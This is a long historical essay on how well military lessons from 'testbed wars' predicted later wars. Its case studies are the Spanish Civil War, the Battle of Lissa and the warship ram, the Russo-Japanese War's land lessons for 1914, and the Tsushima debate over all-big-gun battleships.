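# How well lessons from testbed wars predict the technology of the next war

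## What a testbed war is and how its lessons can be checked

A testbed war is one that outsiders study as a trial of new weapons and methods, hoping to learn what their own next war will be like. The best-known case is the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union sent tanks, aircraft and crews. Britain, France and the United States sent no troops, but their military attachés (officers who work from an embassy and report on foreign forces) followed the fighting. *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026) describes how these observers all saw how tanks performed but drew opposite conclusions. German officers became surer that tanks had to fight in a team with infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns. Most British and French officers took the tanks' defeats as proof that a prepared defence would stop them. Soviet observers reported that tanks spread among the infantry took heavy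 losses and achieved little, but in 1939 the Red Army disbanded its large mechanised formations and spread its tanks among the infantry.

Armies now watch Ukraine much as they watched the Spanish Civil War. Bolton and Nagl report in *Innovation and Adaptation* that the US Army has asked its War College to derive lessons from the war that began in 2022, and the historian Gentile (2023) called Ukraine and Gaza a laboratory for soldiers and analysts. Past wars can help us judge how far to trust such lessons. A lesson from a testbed war transferred if what it predicted also happened in the next war, meaning the later war used as the check.

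### Why armies study other people's wars

A peacetime army prepares for a war that may never come, in a place it cannot know and perhaps against an enemy it does not suspect. Mahnken, in *Learning the Lessons of Modern War*, compares the soldier to a surgeon who reads the journals, watches colleagues and practises on training aids, but operates only once or twice in a career, if at all, and whose teachers had hardly operated either.

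Even the most detailed military exercises fail to simulate combat, as Sterling points out in *Other People's Wars* (2021). In an exercise an umpire decides whether a missile hit, while in a foreign war the missile is fired at a real tank. The opponent in a foreign war is also trying to win, so he hides his weaknesses and drops methods that fail. Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, told the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946 that he had sent fighters, bombers and anti-aircraft guns to Spain partly to learn whether the equipment worked well enough. He kept rotating the crews so that more of them would gain experience. Juntunen's *U.S. Army Attaches and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939* (1990) quotes the American attaché in Spain, Colonel Stephen Fuqua, who wrote in 1937 of a laboratory for equipment and a "dress rehearsal" for the next war.

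### Why a war is a poor experiment

A testbed war is less reliable than a laboratory because it can't be repeated, and small accidents can settle what observers conclude from it. Overt Defense's *Why is it so Hard to Learn from Wars?* (2022) retells an example from William C. Fuller Jr.'s essay *What Is a Military Lesson?* about the German airborne attack on Crete in 1941. The paratroopers suffered heavy casualties, which soured Germany on large airborne assaults, while the Western Allies saw promise in the same battle. Had a few skirmishes gone the other way, or had the German parachute harness allowed men to jump with their rifles, casualties might have been low enough for the Germans to see promise too.

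A war also has no control group. In Spain the Republican side often sent its tanks forward piecemeal, without artillery preparation or proper radios, and lost them. To find out whether the attacks failed because they relied on tanks or because of how commanders used them, an experimenter would run the battle again with the same vehicles and guns but better coordination. Nobody could do that, so each observer guessed the result from what he already believed.

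A testbed war is also fought by different people from the next war. Group Captain D. Colyer, the British air attaché in Paris, visited Nationalist Spain in April 1938 and warned against taking general lessons from a civil war with its own conditions, aims and scale of armament. In *War in Spain*, Temperley similarly complained that year that an army of amateurs was a poor basis for tactical deductions. He was right, although in 1937 he had concluded from the fighting in Spain that recent developments in warfare strengthened the defence.

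This caution can become an excuse for ignoring a war's lessons, since every war is peculiar in some way. Fuller, in Overt Defense's summary, describes two opposite mistakes. In "linear projection", the observer assumes the new war continues a trend he already believes in. In the "significant exception", he dismisses the war because of its peculiarities. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, European officers who made either mistake still expected a short war. Owen, a critic of the rush to learn from Ukraine, goes further. According to an essay in *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, he holds that the future is unknowable and that lessons about particular platforms may draw money away from sound plans. If he is right, few lessons from past testbed wars should have transferred except by luck. We can check whether that happened.

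Observers also often had thin evidence. Juntunen found the American attachés' information from Spain "often random and incomplete". In January 1938 the US Army had thirty-two attachés to cover forty-six countries, and the one in Berlin reported that the Germans guarded everything about their Spanish experience as a state secret. So a bad lesson can come from misleading evidence, where the war or the reports gave a false picture, or from people misreading adequate evidence. These two causes look alike from the outside, and much of the work of studying a case is telling them apart.

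### Drawing a lesson and learning it

In *Other People's Wars*, Sterling examines how the US military studied four foreign wars between 1854 and 1973, and he distinguishes drawing a lesson from learning one. According to Yang's review of the book, an observer draws a lesson by deriving a valid insight from a foreign war, but an armed force learns it only when it changes its behaviour as a result.

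Checking lessons against later wars requires a slightly looser definition, because the aim is to find out whether an insight was valid. A lesson drawn is therefore any conclusion that observers reached about a war, sound or unsound. A lesson learned is a lesson drawn that changed what an armed force buys, teaches or does, for better or worse. For example, Tsar Alexander III admired the cavalry operations of the American Civil War and in the 1880s reformed the whole Russian cavalry based on them, over fierce objections. After 1870, when Prussia and its allies fielded 1.1 million men against an initial French force of no more than 560,000, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Russia all adopted some form of conscription.

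The Red Army's observers in Spain had seen what happened to dispersed tanks, but by 1939 the army had not applied the lesson. Stalin's purge had killed Marshal Tukhachevsky, the leading advocate of massed armour, and Rehman argues that officers could no longer openly defend ideas associated with him.

Gentile wants to drop "learned" from the phrase "lessons learned" because learning a bad lesson can do harm. His example is the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual. Its advocates drew on the British campaign in Malaya and the American one in Vietnam, and he thinks the resulting doctrine kept officers in Iraq and Afghanistan from thinking about strategy in any other way.

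### What a lesson is about

Fuller insists that a lesson has to tell somebody what to do. He criticises John Warden, a retired US Air Force colonel, for listing the longbow at Agincourt and the tank at Cambrai among the neglected lessons of history. Fuller says these examples only describe how well a weapon worked.

A lesson can be checked only if it contains a forecast. For example, "Drones will destroy tanks in the next war, so buy drones" may turn out wrong, whereas "Drones destroyed many tanks" will stay true whatever happens later. Overt Defense notes that anyone who expects drones to be indispensable also expects the enemy's defences against them to fall short. A countermeasure, meaning a weapon, device or tactic adopted to cancel an opponent's advantage, can therefore make a lesson wrong even if everyone understood the original war correctly.

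Lessons also differ in level, that is, in what they are about. Spain supplies an example of each:

- A family of technology. Air combat over Spain gave the Royal Air Force data on how biplanes compared with monoplanes, and made it more confident that the fast monoplane fighter was the type to build.
- A particular weapon. The German Panzer I, a small tank with two machine guns, could not cope with the Soviet T-26 and its 45 mm cannon.
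- A method of use. German fighter pilots gave up tight groups of three and flew in loose groups of four, made up of two pairs.
- The effect on how wars go. Temperley's view that the defence had grown stronger belongs here, as did the expectation in London that bombing would break civilian morale.

An army can be right about a gun and wrong about the war, so a single verdict on "the lessons of Spain" would hide most of these differences. Lessons about a whole war also depend on more things staying the same than lessons about one weapon. An observer can learn that machine-gun bullets do not stop a T-26 from a short test with a tank and a machine gun. To predict that the defender will have the advantage in a European war, he has to be right about both sides' training, numbers, commanders and countermeasures several years ahead.

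Armies can believe a lesson that proves wrong (a false lesson) or ignore one that was available and right (a missed lesson). Some of the counterinsurgency advocates whom Gentile criticises drew a false lesson when they argued that future wars would look nothing like the large-scale battles of the past, and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 refuted them. The British army missed a lesson when senior gunners overruled younger ones who wanted to adopt indirect fire (shooting from behind cover at targets the crew cannot see) after its success in the Russo-Japanese War. The Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For?* recounts this from the work of the historian Jonathan Bailey. False lessons are easier to find because they appear in manuals, budgets and speeches. A missed lesson may appear in just a few junior officers' reports, and historians know to look for those only after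 the next war has proved them right.

### The record for each lesson

Recording the same six entries for each lesson makes it possible to compare wars as different as a naval battle in 1866 and a drone war in the 2020s. The table shows these entries for the belief that a European war would be short, which Fuller and Overt Defense both describe.

| Entry | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
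| Lesson | The conclusion, in a form that a later war could contradict | A war between the European powers will last weeks or months |
| Level | Family of technology, particular weapon, method of use, or effect on how wars go | Effect on how wars go |
| Holder | Who believed it, and whether they could act on it | Nearly all European military leaders; the financier Ivan Bloch was a rare dissenter |
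| Next war | What happened | 1914–18: more than four years of attrition |
| Verdict | Transferred, partly, failed or not tested | Failed |
| Cause | Why it held or did not | Misread evidence: officers expected the pattern of Europe's recent wars to continue |

It matters who held a lesson, because somebody nearly always gets it right. Bloch foresaw a long war of attrition, but he commanded no army, so his foresight is little evidence of how well armies learn. A lesson is marked "partly" if it held only for a time, on one front, or under conditions that its holders had not mentioned. It is marked "not tested" if the expected war did not break out or did not involve the weapon or opponent in question. An untested lesson gets no credit for not having been proved wrong.

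A lesson can fail because the evidence was misleading, because observers misread it, or because something changed afterwards, such as the arrival of a countermeasure or a better weapon. The most important distinction is between later changes and the other two causes. Better reporting might have corrected misleading evidence, and more candid analysis might have prevented misreading. An observer could only have allowed for a later change by saying how long he expected his lesson to last.

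### The limits of the method

The wars available are few, and people remember them because they were dramatic. Another essay in *War Room* complains that too many writers deduce their "proofs" from a handful of well-known examples, and seven wars between 1866 and the present are still a handful. Three of Sterling's four cases (the Russo-Japanese War, Spain and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War) are among the seven, so even separate selections overlap. Famous cases probably also overrepresent failure, because collections of blunders tend to leave out modest successes, such as Britain's decision to speed up its purchase of the two-pounder anti-tank gun after seeing the war in Spain. Twenty lessons from one war are not twenty independent trials, since the same terrain, armies and luck lie behind all of them. A base rate (how often something of this kind has happened before, which a forecaster uses as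 a starting point) drawn from these wars will therefore be rough, and possibly too pessimistic.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. Anyone judging the lessons of Spain already knows what happened in May 1940, which makes it easy to pick out the reports that deserved attention. Searle, in *Ideology and Total War*, describes a broad consensus among military historians that the Germans learned the key lessons of Spain and the Soviet armed forces did not. Rehman's account is more mixed. The weaknesses of the T-26 in Spain informed the design of the T-34, so the Soviet Union learned about tank design while abandoning its earlier method of fighting with tanks. The next war is also a single trial, as subject to chance as Crete was.

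Finally, armies can change the next war by acting on a lesson about it. If every army concludes from Ukraine that drones decide battles and responds by buying jammers and interceptors, drones will do worse in the next war. The lesson will then look wrong, even though it was sound when observers drew it and failed because armies acted on it. Overt Defense raised this possibility in 2022, when it noted that the US Army planned to build anti-drone systems into its combat units and asked whether such defences would spread fast enough to make the lesson redundant. Anyone checking a lesson should therefore record when it was drawn, and should not count a failure caused by a countermeasure as an error of observation.

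## The Battle of Lissa in 1866 and the warship's ram

The earliest of the seven testbed wars was fought by Prussia and Italy against Austria in 1866. Foreign naval officers took their main lesson from the morning of 20 July, when the Italian and Austrian fleets met off Lissa (today Vis), an island in the Adriatic. It was the first fleet battle between ironclads, steam warships with iron plates over their sides, and nobody knew how such ships would fight. The Austrians won, and their flagship sank one of Italy's largest ships by steaming into it. For the next forty years navies gave their big ships a ram, a strengthened spur projecting underwater from the bow, so that they could do the same.

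### How the Re d'Italia sank

On paper Italy had the stronger fleet. Admiral Persano had twelve armoured ships against seven under the Austrian commander, Tegetthoff, and better guns, since the Austrians still relied mostly on old smoothbores. Tegetthoff drew up his ships in three wedges, one behind another, and told the armoured ones to charge and sink the enemy. Persano formed a long single line. Shortly before the fleets met, he halted to move from his flagship, the Re d'Italia, to the turret ship Affondatore. He did not tell his captains, and the halt opened a gap in the line. The Austrian ironclads steamed through the gap without ramming any ships.

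Both fleets then turned back into a confused fight in thick smoke. An Austrian shot tore off the Re d'Italia's rudder. The ship went ahead, then astern, and had almost stopped when Tegetthoff's flagship, the Erzherzog Ferdinand Max, rammed its port side at full speed. The Re d'Italia sank within about three minutes, with most of its crew.

The guns looked feeble beside the ram. Italian gunners fired wildly in a heavy swell and missed with whole broadsides at close range, and most of the shots that hit armour failed to get through four or five inches of iron. Of the 38 Austrians who died, 24 were aboard the Kaiser, a wooden ship.

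The ram had less success during the rest of the morning. The Kaiser rammed the ironclad Re di Portogallo but failed to sink it, and lost its own bowsprit and foremast. The Affondatore, which had a 26-foot ram, tried to hit the Kaiser and failed. Meanwhile a shell set fire to the small armoured ship Palestro, which later blew up. Guns and ramming therefore destroyed one Italian armoured ship each, and the rammed ship was sunk only after gunfire had broken its rudder. The Italian fleet also had problems unrelated to weapons. Persano had spent the previous two days bombarding the island's forts, one of his damaged ironclads had gone home, and his captains did not know which ship he was in.

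### Building ships to ram

Britain laid down HMS Hotspur in 1868, two years after the battle. Its crew was to fire a single heavy gun just before the charge to confuse the enemy, then sink the enemy ship with the ram. HMS Rupert, completed in 1874, had two turret guns and was also designed to sink ships by ramming. A newspaper article of 1872, *British Rams*, called the Rupert "one huge projectile" and relied on two precedents, Lissa and the Confederate ironclad Merrimac's attack on the anchored Cumberland in the American Civil War.

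Some ram enthusiasts wanted ships without heavy guns, because gun smoke might blind the captain at the critical moment. Admiral Sir George Sartorius pressed the Admiralty for such a ship until it built HMS Polyphemus, completed in 1882. She had a low hull curved like a turtle's back, a speed of 18 knots, torpedoes and a powerful ram. As late as March 1896, The Engineer's *The US Ram Katahdin* described an American ship of 2,183 tons whose ram was a 14-ton casting, with girders converging on it from the deck, keel and sides.

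Ship design and tactics changed to suit ramming. A captain who means to ram points his bow at the enemy, so designers arranged heavy guns to fire ahead, which weakened the broadside somewhat. Tacticians proposed that fleets advance side by side (line abreast) or in triangles of three ships. Wilson, in *Ironclads in Action* (1896), recalled that the triangles had been in great favour some years before. In 1883 George Elliot gave a lecture to the Royal United Service Institution in London titled *The Ram: The Prominent Feature of Future Naval Victories*. In 1890 *Fleet Tactics*, an American essay, still ranked Lissa as the most important of the few recent battles that an officer could study.

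### Why the ram seemed a sound choice

Navies had better reasons to adopt the ram than its later record suggests. A ship's armour reached only a few feet below the waterline, because armour over the whole bottom would have been too heavy. A ram struck the thin, unprotected hull below the armour.

Heavy guns also fired slowly. A ship steaming at 14 knots covered 1,000 yards in just over two minutes, so a defender had time for perhaps one or two rounds from each heavy gun. Few would hit. Even in 1894, by Wilson's estimate, Chinese gunners hit with only about four per cent of their heaviest shells. A captain who charged from 1,000 yards in the 1870s could expect to reach the enemy ship. Since a ship needed a bow anyway, shaping it into a ram seemed an inexpensive precaution.

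Peacetime accidents then seemed to confirm that the ram was effective. In September 1875 HMS Iron Duke ran into HMS Vanguard in fog off the Irish coast at less than seven knots. The Iron Duke was almost undamaged, but the Vanguard sank about an hour later. In 1878 the German König Wilhelm sank the Grosser Kurfürst off Folkestone, killing more than half of her 497 men. According to Wilson, the loss of the Vanguard made English opinion more favourable to the ram.

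That inference confused two quantities. The chance that a ram sinks an enemy is the chance of hitting him multiplied by the chance that a hit is fatal:

P(sinking) = P(hit) × P(sinking, given a hit)

The accidents showed that a rammed ship was likely to sink. They showed almost nothing about the chance of hitting an enemy, because the ships were steaming in company, only 110 yards apart in the German case, and nobody tried to keep out of reach until the last moments. The evidence for that chance came from Lissa, where the one fatal hit was on a ship that could not steer. People remembered the Re d'Italia sinking in three minutes, but few asked how many times captains had tried to ram that day and missed.

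The worst accident came on 22 June 1893. Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon, commanding Britain's Mediterranean fleet, ordered two columns of ships 1,200 yards apart to turn towards each other, although each leading ship had a turning circle about 800 yards across. HMS Camperdown rammed his flagship, HMS Victoria, which capsized and sank, killing Tryon and hundreds of his crew. According to Hansard, in January 1897 the MP Gibson Bowles asked the Admiralty whether other ships had nearly rammed vessels sailing with them, and noted the growing range of guns.

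### Clowes counts the attempts

In January 1894, seven months after the Victoria sank, the naval writer William Laird Clowes read a paper called "The Ram, in Action and in Accident" to the Royal United Service Institution. He began with a testable version of the ram advocates' belief, that a captain with slightly more speed and good handling can ram an opponent without much difficulty, even if the opponent has full control of his ship and plenty of room. Clowes then collected 74 rammings and attempted rammings from modern warfare and recorded what happened to both ships.

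The Spectator summarised the results the same month. In 32 of the 74 cases neither ship was damaged. In the other 42, the attacker got off lightly in 24, suffered about as much as its target in seven and suffered worse in seven. Thirteen targets and one attacker sank. All thirteen targets were in narrow waters, unmanageable or at anchor. Using the same paper, Wilson counted twenty targets sunk, disabled or badly damaged, only one of which had been under steam with room to manoeuvre. Clowes concluded that when both ships had sea room and full control, trying to ram was riskier than trying to get away.

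The same count shows that the ram was useful against ships that could not move freely but had sunk none that could. An advocate could still have quoted the overall figures in its favour, since thirteen targets sank but only one attacker did, and about 18 per cent of attempts sank the target. Those figures combine attacks on both kinds of ship.

The Spectator's account doesn't give the number of the 74 attempts that were against free-moving ships, so it is unclear how much weight the lack of sinkings among them deserves. If a ram sinks its target with probability p, the chance of no sinkings in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 such attempts, a true rate above about 10 per cent would have produced at least one sinking 95 times in 100. With only ten attempts, the true rate would have had to exceed about 26 per cent to make a sinking that likely. The real rate was probably lower than the records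 imply, since failed attempts were less likely to be recorded than sinkings. A careful reader in 1894 should have concluded that the ram was a weapon for finishing off disabled ships, and that no navy should design a ship or a battle plan around ramming an opponent that could still manoeuvre.

Much of this evidence was already old. As Wilson noted, few of the many ramming attempts in the American Civil War had succeeded, so someone could have made a shorter version of the count before Britain laid down the Hotspur. The count also had little effect. The Spectator's report ended with the question of whether builders might case a ramming ship in enough wood to make it virtually unsinkable. Sandler (1976) found in *The Day of the Ram* that every ironclad up to HMS Dreadnought, completed in 1906, had a ram, and that the weapon had succeeded twice, both times in the 1860s. He must have set a stricter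 standard than Clowes, who listed thirteen sinkings.

### The Yalu and Tsushima

On 17 September 1894, eight months after Clowes spoke, the Chinese and Japanese fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu river in the first major fleet battle since Lissa. The Chinese advanced in line abreast with their bows towards the enemy, and their two battleships had guns arranged for fighting that way. The Japanese steamed in line ahead, one behind another. They were faster, and for most of the battle they stayed more than 2,000 yards away and used quick-firing guns, which fired three to six times as many rounds as older types.

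Neither side rammed an enemy ship. The Chinese cruiser Chih Yuen sank while trying to ram one. The Tsi Yuen, also Chinese, collided with another ship in its own fleet while leaving the battle, and that ship sank. China lost five ships in all.

Wilson refused to read too much into this, because the ships were small by European standards and the Chinese crews were half raw recruits. He still thought the weaker of two European fleets might force a close fight, in which somebody might use the ram. This is the "significant exception" that Fuller warned against, though Wilson had reasonable grounds for it and treated the ram as a marginal weapon. He also remarked that each naval expert seemed to get from the battle "confirmation of his own particular fancies".

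European-style battleships fought at Tsushima in May 1905, where the Japanese opened fire on a Russian fleet at several thousand yards and destroyed it with guns and torpedoes. Navies argued about the gunnery, but no ship in the battle sank an enemy with its ram.

### Why the lesson failed

Tegetthoff's ships could get close because guns in 1866 did little harm to armour at any distance. Dawlish Chronicles' *Collision of HMS Hannibal and HMS Prince George 1903*, a naval historian's blog post, attributes the victory to short effective gun ranges, which progress in guns and torpedoes soon ended. At 14 knots, a ramming ship takes more than four minutes to cover 2,000 yards and nearly thirteen to cover 6,000, under fire from guns that shoot several times faster than those of 1866. These figures assume a stationary target. If the target steams away and the attacker is two knots faster, closing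 a gap of 1,000 yards takes about fifteen minutes. By the 1890s the attacker also had to come within reach of the target's torpedoes, which Wilson thought had pushed the ram into the background.

Better guns only partly explain why the ram failed. At the Yalu in 1894, each of the two Chinese battleships took about 200 hits and could still fight, so armour was still withstanding guns. The ram failed there because the Japanese could steer and had every reason to keep away. Clowes's record of attempts to ram ships under control supports this, and most of it comes from years when guns were still weak. Observers had misread Lissa by treating a rudderless ship as a typical target. Longer gun ranges later removed whatever chance a well-handled ram still had.

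Ramming did come back when ships fought at close quarters. *The Sea Bayonet*, a 1916 newspaper article, reported that British and Russian light cruisers were successfully ramming submarines and destroyers, a generation after "statistics proved to the world" that the ram had no place in battle.

### The record for Lissa

Lissa also taught that armour worked, and that lesson did better for a time.

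| Lesson | Level | Holder | Next war | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleets will win battles by ramming | Effect on how wars go | Elliot and many other officers; navies acted on it | Yalu 1894, Tsushima 1905: no ship sank an enemy by ramming | Failed | Misread evidence, then a later change: longer-ranged guns and torpedoes |
| Fleets should attack bows-on, in line abreast or wedges | Method of use | Tacticians in several navies; the Chinese fleet used line abreast | Yalu: line abreast lost to line ahead | Failed, on one badly handled trial | Later change: quick-firing guns rewarded ships that fired broadside |
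| Ships with the ram as main weapon are worth building | Particular weapon | British and US navies | None of these ships fought in a fleet battle | Not tested | None to record |
| Armour will keep a ship afloat under gunfire | Family of technology | Nearly all naval designers | Held at the Yalu; at Tsushima gunfire sank armoured battleships | Partly | Later change: more powerful guns and shells |

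## The Russo-Japanese War and the First World War

Russia and Japan fought a war over Korea and Manchuria from February 1904 to September 1905. Its last great battle was at sea, at Tsushima. On land, the two armies faced trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and heavy artillery together, a decade before the First World War. All the great powers sent officers to watch. Most European armies still believed in 1914 that resolute infantry could storm a defended position.

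### Who watched, and what they could see

The historian R. M. Connaughton counts as many as a hundred military observers from sixteen countries (extract posted as Far Outliers' *Foreign Observers of Russo-Japanese War*, 2021). The armed forces of Britain, Japan's ally since 1902, had never made a greater effort to learn from a foreign campaign, according to *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (Lone and Towle, 1998). Generals Sir Ian Hamilton and Sir William Nicholson joined the Japanese, while General Sir Montagu Gerard and Colonel W. H. W. Waters joined the Russians. The US Army sent eight officers. Between December 1905 and March 1907, the French General Staff wrote sixteen notes on the war's lessons, which Tachikawa examines in *フランスから見た日露戦争* ("The Russo-Japanese War Seen from France").

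Several of these officers later held senior posts in the First World War, where they had the power to act on what they had seen. *The consequences of World War Zero* (De Winter, 2020) compares four of them: Hamilton, who commanded the Gallipoli landings in 1915, the Italian Enrico Caviglia, the German Max Hoffmann and the American John Pershing.

The Japanese told the observers little and kept many of them waiting in Tokyo. Their hosts disliked being watched and did not want anyone to think that the British were directing Japan's war. The British observers also quarrelled among themselves, and Hamilton dismissed Nicholson as a desk-bound soldier. Gerard died during the campaign. The War Office never printed his reports, although Towle ranks some of them among the best that any officer wrote.

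The worst fighting took place at Port Arthur, Russia's fortified naval base. The first general assault failed, and machine guns and artillery left Japanese infantry hanging on the wire. In December 1904 the Japanese took 203 Metre Hill, where their spotters could see the harbour. They directed the fire of eighteen 11-inch howitzers, with a range of about seven miles, onto the Russian ships. An observer who reached Port Arthur could therefore have learned what happened to unsupported infantry and what heavy guns could do with indirect fire.

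### How costly attacks became an argument for attacking

By 1904 European staffs knew that modern rifles and artillery could stop infantry in the open. The title of Howard's (1984) study of what armies expected in 1914, *Men against Fire*, sums up the problem. Britain had faced it in South Africa from 1899, when Boer farmers with magazine rifles held off regular troops. The British army then spread its infantry out, but many officers distrusted the change because scattered men are hard to lead and may lie down instead of advancing. According to the history website Roads to the Great War (2020), theorists needed a field test of whether infantry could still cross ground swept by fire, and treated the war in Manchuria as that test.

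Observers tried to explain how Japan had won the war when its infantry had repeatedly attacked entrenched Russians and lost heavily. The two armies had broadly similar weapons, so the observers looked for the explanation in the soldiers themselves. Hamilton thought that Japanese parents and schools had bred a nation of potential fighters, and he wanted Britain to do the same. Many of his colleagues had already believed that Britain was growing decadent before they travelled out.

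This made it easy to treat losses to firepower as unavoidable in an attack, and morale as the willingness to accept them. An army could then prepare for machine guns by training men to keep advancing and by holding them close enough together for a bayonet charge. RealClearHistory's *Bias, Rejection of Military History Stunts Growth* (2022) recounts Hamilton's report that disciplined and determined infantry would always win, even against entrenchments. In 1910 Brigadier Kiggell, a senior British staff officer, argued that Manchuria had disproved the idea that firearms alone would decide battles, and that the bayonet still won them.

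This argument left out how the Japanese had won. They broke into Port Arthur only after heavy artillery had wrecked its defences, and they forced the Russians out of Liaoyang and Mukden by marching round their flanks. All three battles required courage, but it succeeded only where the attackers also had heavy guns or an open flank. Poor Russian generalship also made the attacks look more effective than they were, and Hamilton had not been at Port Arthur to see the assaults fail.

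The premise about Japanese spirit was doubtful too. Lone quotes an infantry captain who complained in a provincial newspaper in April 1905 that a group of volunteers for officer training smelled of perfume and pomade, and that only three of about forty were reading seriously during a break.

Other British observers, Tulloch and Hart Synnot on the Japanese side and Gerard and Holman on the Russian, reported that both armies had spread out their infantry because of enemy fire. This agreed with British experience in South Africa. Conservative officers replied that the Japanese had won by immense courage and by turning movements. They were right about the turning movements, but the success of those movements should have made them doubt frontal attacks. Their view gradually prevailed, and British tactics became more conservative in the years after the war.

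Cavalry officers also explained away what they saw. Russian and Japanese horsemen mostly dismounted and fought with carbines. Most British observers blamed this on poor cavalry or unsuitable ground, and did not conclude that modern fire had made the charge obsolete.

Some Europeans repeated the infantry argument during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. They admired the Bulgarian attacks that drove the Ottomans back through Thrace, and paid less attention to how the same army failed against the fortified Chataldja lines a few weeks later.

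### The test of 1914

The French army carried the offensive reading furthest. In October 1913 it adopted regulations under which it recognised no law except the offensive. On 22 August 1914 alone about 27,000 French soldiers died, many of them in infantry attacks with little artillery support. The belief that morale could beat firepower had failed. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea, and for the next three years neither side's assaults broke through them for good.

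The Russo-Japanese War's lesson about howitzers held in the First World War. In August 1914 German heavy howitzers smashed the Belgian forts at Liège, and every army then rushed to get more heavy guns that could fire from behind cover. *World War Zero*, a review of recent scholarship, describes Port Arthur as a possible test ground for Verdun, the ten-month battle of 1916. The British gunners who had resisted indirect fire after 1905 had to adopt it during the war.

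Cavalry officers were wrong about France and Belgium, where horsemen had little chance to charge, but not about every front. In October 1917 Australian mounted troops charged Ottoman trenches at Beersheba in Palestine and took the town, so the value of cavalry depended on the ground and the opponent.

### Did the observers see correctly after all?

The magazine publisher HistoryNet calls the idea that the generals failed to note the lessons of Manchuria "laughable", since every great power sent observers, whose reports staff officers studied in detail. On this view, the armies of 1914 knew that attacks would be bloody and accepted the casualties because they expected the war to be decided quickly. They could not foresee how long it would last or how densely troops would fill the front.

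The war in Manchuria was a poor guide to how long the First World War would last. It ended after nineteen months with both sides in serious trouble. Revolution had broken out in Russia, and after Mukden the Japanese chief of staff, Yamagata, recognised that his army could not continue. According to another HistoryNet article, Japan had bankrupted its treasury and used up its men and munitions. An observer could reasonably have inferred that modern war exhausts a country within two years. But Japan depended on loans raised in London and New York, while the larger industrial states of Europe could tax, borrow, conscript and manufacture for much longer.

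The argument about density also has some force. At Mukden, according to the Austrian Bundesheer, 300,000 men faced each other along roughly 100 kilometres for several weeks. Most histories give each army about that strength, which works out at three men per metre of front. Even so, the Japanese found a flank to march round. The western front of late 1914 was about 700 kilometres long, with the sea at one end and neutral Switzerland at the other. At Mukden's density, holding it took

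700,000 metres × 3 men per metre = 2.1 million men

on each side. France and Germany each mobilised more than three million. Once they had filled the line, neither could win as the Japanese had won at Liaoyang and Mukden.

This defence excuses some of the errors. Staffs knew roughly how many reservists their neighbours could call up, so they could have done the sum, but they would also have had to guess that both sides' opening campaigns would fail, which was much harder. Nordlund (2013), who studied British war correspondents in Manchuria, warns against reading the period through memories of the First World War, because people in 1905 worked from the ideas of their own time. But the fighting at Port Arthur had already refuted Hamilton's claim about determined infantry while he was in Manchuria.

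Observers also played down the war's lessons at first because it took place on the other side of the world, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *The Russo-Japanese War and World History*. An officer could therefore use the Japanese victories to support the offensive and blame the casualties on local conditions.

### Tsushima and the all-big-gun ship

Navies drew rather more accurate lessons from the war than armies did. On 27 and 28 May 1905 Admiral Togo destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic and was trying to reach Vladivostok. Navies were then deciding whether new battleships should carry a few heavy guns and many medium ones, as Togo's did, or only heavy guns. Britain was already designing HMS Dreadnought, a fast ship with ten 12-inch guns and no medium ones.

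Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the most influential naval writer of the day, had taught that a navy should keep its battleships together and win command of the sea in battle. In *Reflections, Historic and Other*, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in June 1906, he used the Battle of Tsushima to argue against the new type of battleship.

Mahan based his case against speed on geometry. If the Russians were a distance d due south of Togo and steering north-east when he turned east, the two courses would meet d from Togo but d√2, or about 1.41d, from the Russians. To arrive at the same time, the Russians would have to steam about 41 per cent faster, say fourteen knots to Togo's ten. Mahan argued that no fleet could expect such an advantage, so Togo had beaten them by good scouting and a good position. He added that a fleet moves at the speed of its slowest ship, so a fast new battleship would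 have to wait for the older ones.

He based his case for medium guns on a comparison of the two fleets. By his count the Japanese could fire 17 heavy guns and 110 medium ones to one side. The Russians had more than double the heavy guns but little more than half the medium ones, and they lost. Medium guns fired faster, brought down funnels and blinded crews with bursting shells. He warned against generalising too dogmatically from so few instances.

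Lieutenant Commander William Sims, the US Navy's gunnery expert, replied later that year in *The Inherent Tactical Qualities of All-Big-Gun, One Calibre Battleships*, partly by disputing Mahan's facts. Mahan had taken the Russian speed as twelve knots. Sims thought it was no more than nine, based on an account by the American Lieutenant R. D. White, according to Brown's *The Russo-Japanese War*, a study of the Royal Navy's technical lessons from the war. Since the Japanese reached about fifteen knots, their advantage may have been twice what Mahan allowed. Sims also used a chart of the battle to argue that the Japanese hit only while the range was changing slowly. If so, speed may have helped their gunners as well as their admiral, because a faster fleet can choose a course that keeps the range steady.

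Scientific American's *With the Baltic Fleet at Tsushima* complained that accounts of great battles by technically qualified eyewitnesses reached the public only after many months, and called White's account the best so far. In a letter to President Theodore Roosevelt of October 1906, Mahan objected that Sims had used too few sources and that his own were better. He also thought that Sims put his faith in machinery, while he himself would put resources into men. The U.S. Naval Institute's *A Further Argument for the Big Ship* (1906) argued that Mahan had presented the facts well but let a prejudice against big ships distort his conclusions. RealClearBooks' *The Most Underrated Military Strategist* (2015) judges that Sims soundly defeated Mahan in the debate.

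Tsushima did not settle whether a few big guns were better than many smaller ones. Brown lists the hits on the captured battleship Orel as five 12-inch shells, two 10-inch, nine 8-inch, thirty-nine 6-inch and twenty-one smaller. The few 12-inch hits delivered a large share of the explosive, but the many small ones sent splinters through the crews fighting fires and plugging holes, so both sides could cite the ship as evidence. The battle of the Yellow Sea on 10 August 1904 gave better evidence for big guns. Ships opened fire there at over 12,000 yards, where only salvos from several heavy guns offered much chance of hitting.

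John Jellicoe, then in charge of British naval ordnance, largely ignored the war when he defended the all-big-gun ship, and argued instead from the hits that British crews scored in target practice. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, accepted the prediction of long-range battles in the reports of Captain Pakenham, the chief British naval observer, but rejected Pakenham's view that each gun should be aimed independently. Towle thinks Fisher was right to reject it, since all effective naval gunnery in the First World War was centrally controlled. On this question, target practice taught more than Tsushima did, although *A Break in the Clouds* (2024), an essay that compares British and American readings of the battle, holds that real wars teach a navy more conclusively than studies and simulations.

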